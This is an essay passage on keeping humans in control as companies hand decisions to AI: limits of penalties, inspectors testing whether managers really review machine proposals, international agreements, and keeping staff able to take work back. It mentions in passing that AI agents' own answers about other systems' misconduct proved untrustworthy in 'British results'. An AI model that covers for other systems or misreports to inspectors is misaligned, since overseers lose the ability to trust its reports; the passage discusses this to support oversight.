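Penalties can't rise for ever either, since a company can't pay more than it has. So inspectors need a good chance of finding out who really makes the decisions. This is difficult when a manager can approve 500 machine proposals in an hour without reading them. Inspectors could count how often managers reject proposals, or slip in some bad ones to see whether anyone notices. If they use AI for this work, they need systems that will report other systems' misconduct, and the British results suggest that they shouldn't rely only on the agents' own answers.

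The rule also has to apply to every serious competitor. A law can do that within a country, but no international inspector has the power to fine a government, and a state that held back alone might fall behind in wealth and weapons. Governments would need an agreement and a way to check that the others were keeping it. Models people can already download make this harder, because no government can recall every copy.

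Finally, people have to be able to take control back. A port that lets machines schedule its ships can return the job to people only if enough of them still know how to do it. The port would have to pay them to practise work it no longer needs them to do, and if it were losing money, its managers would be tempted to cut that expense first.
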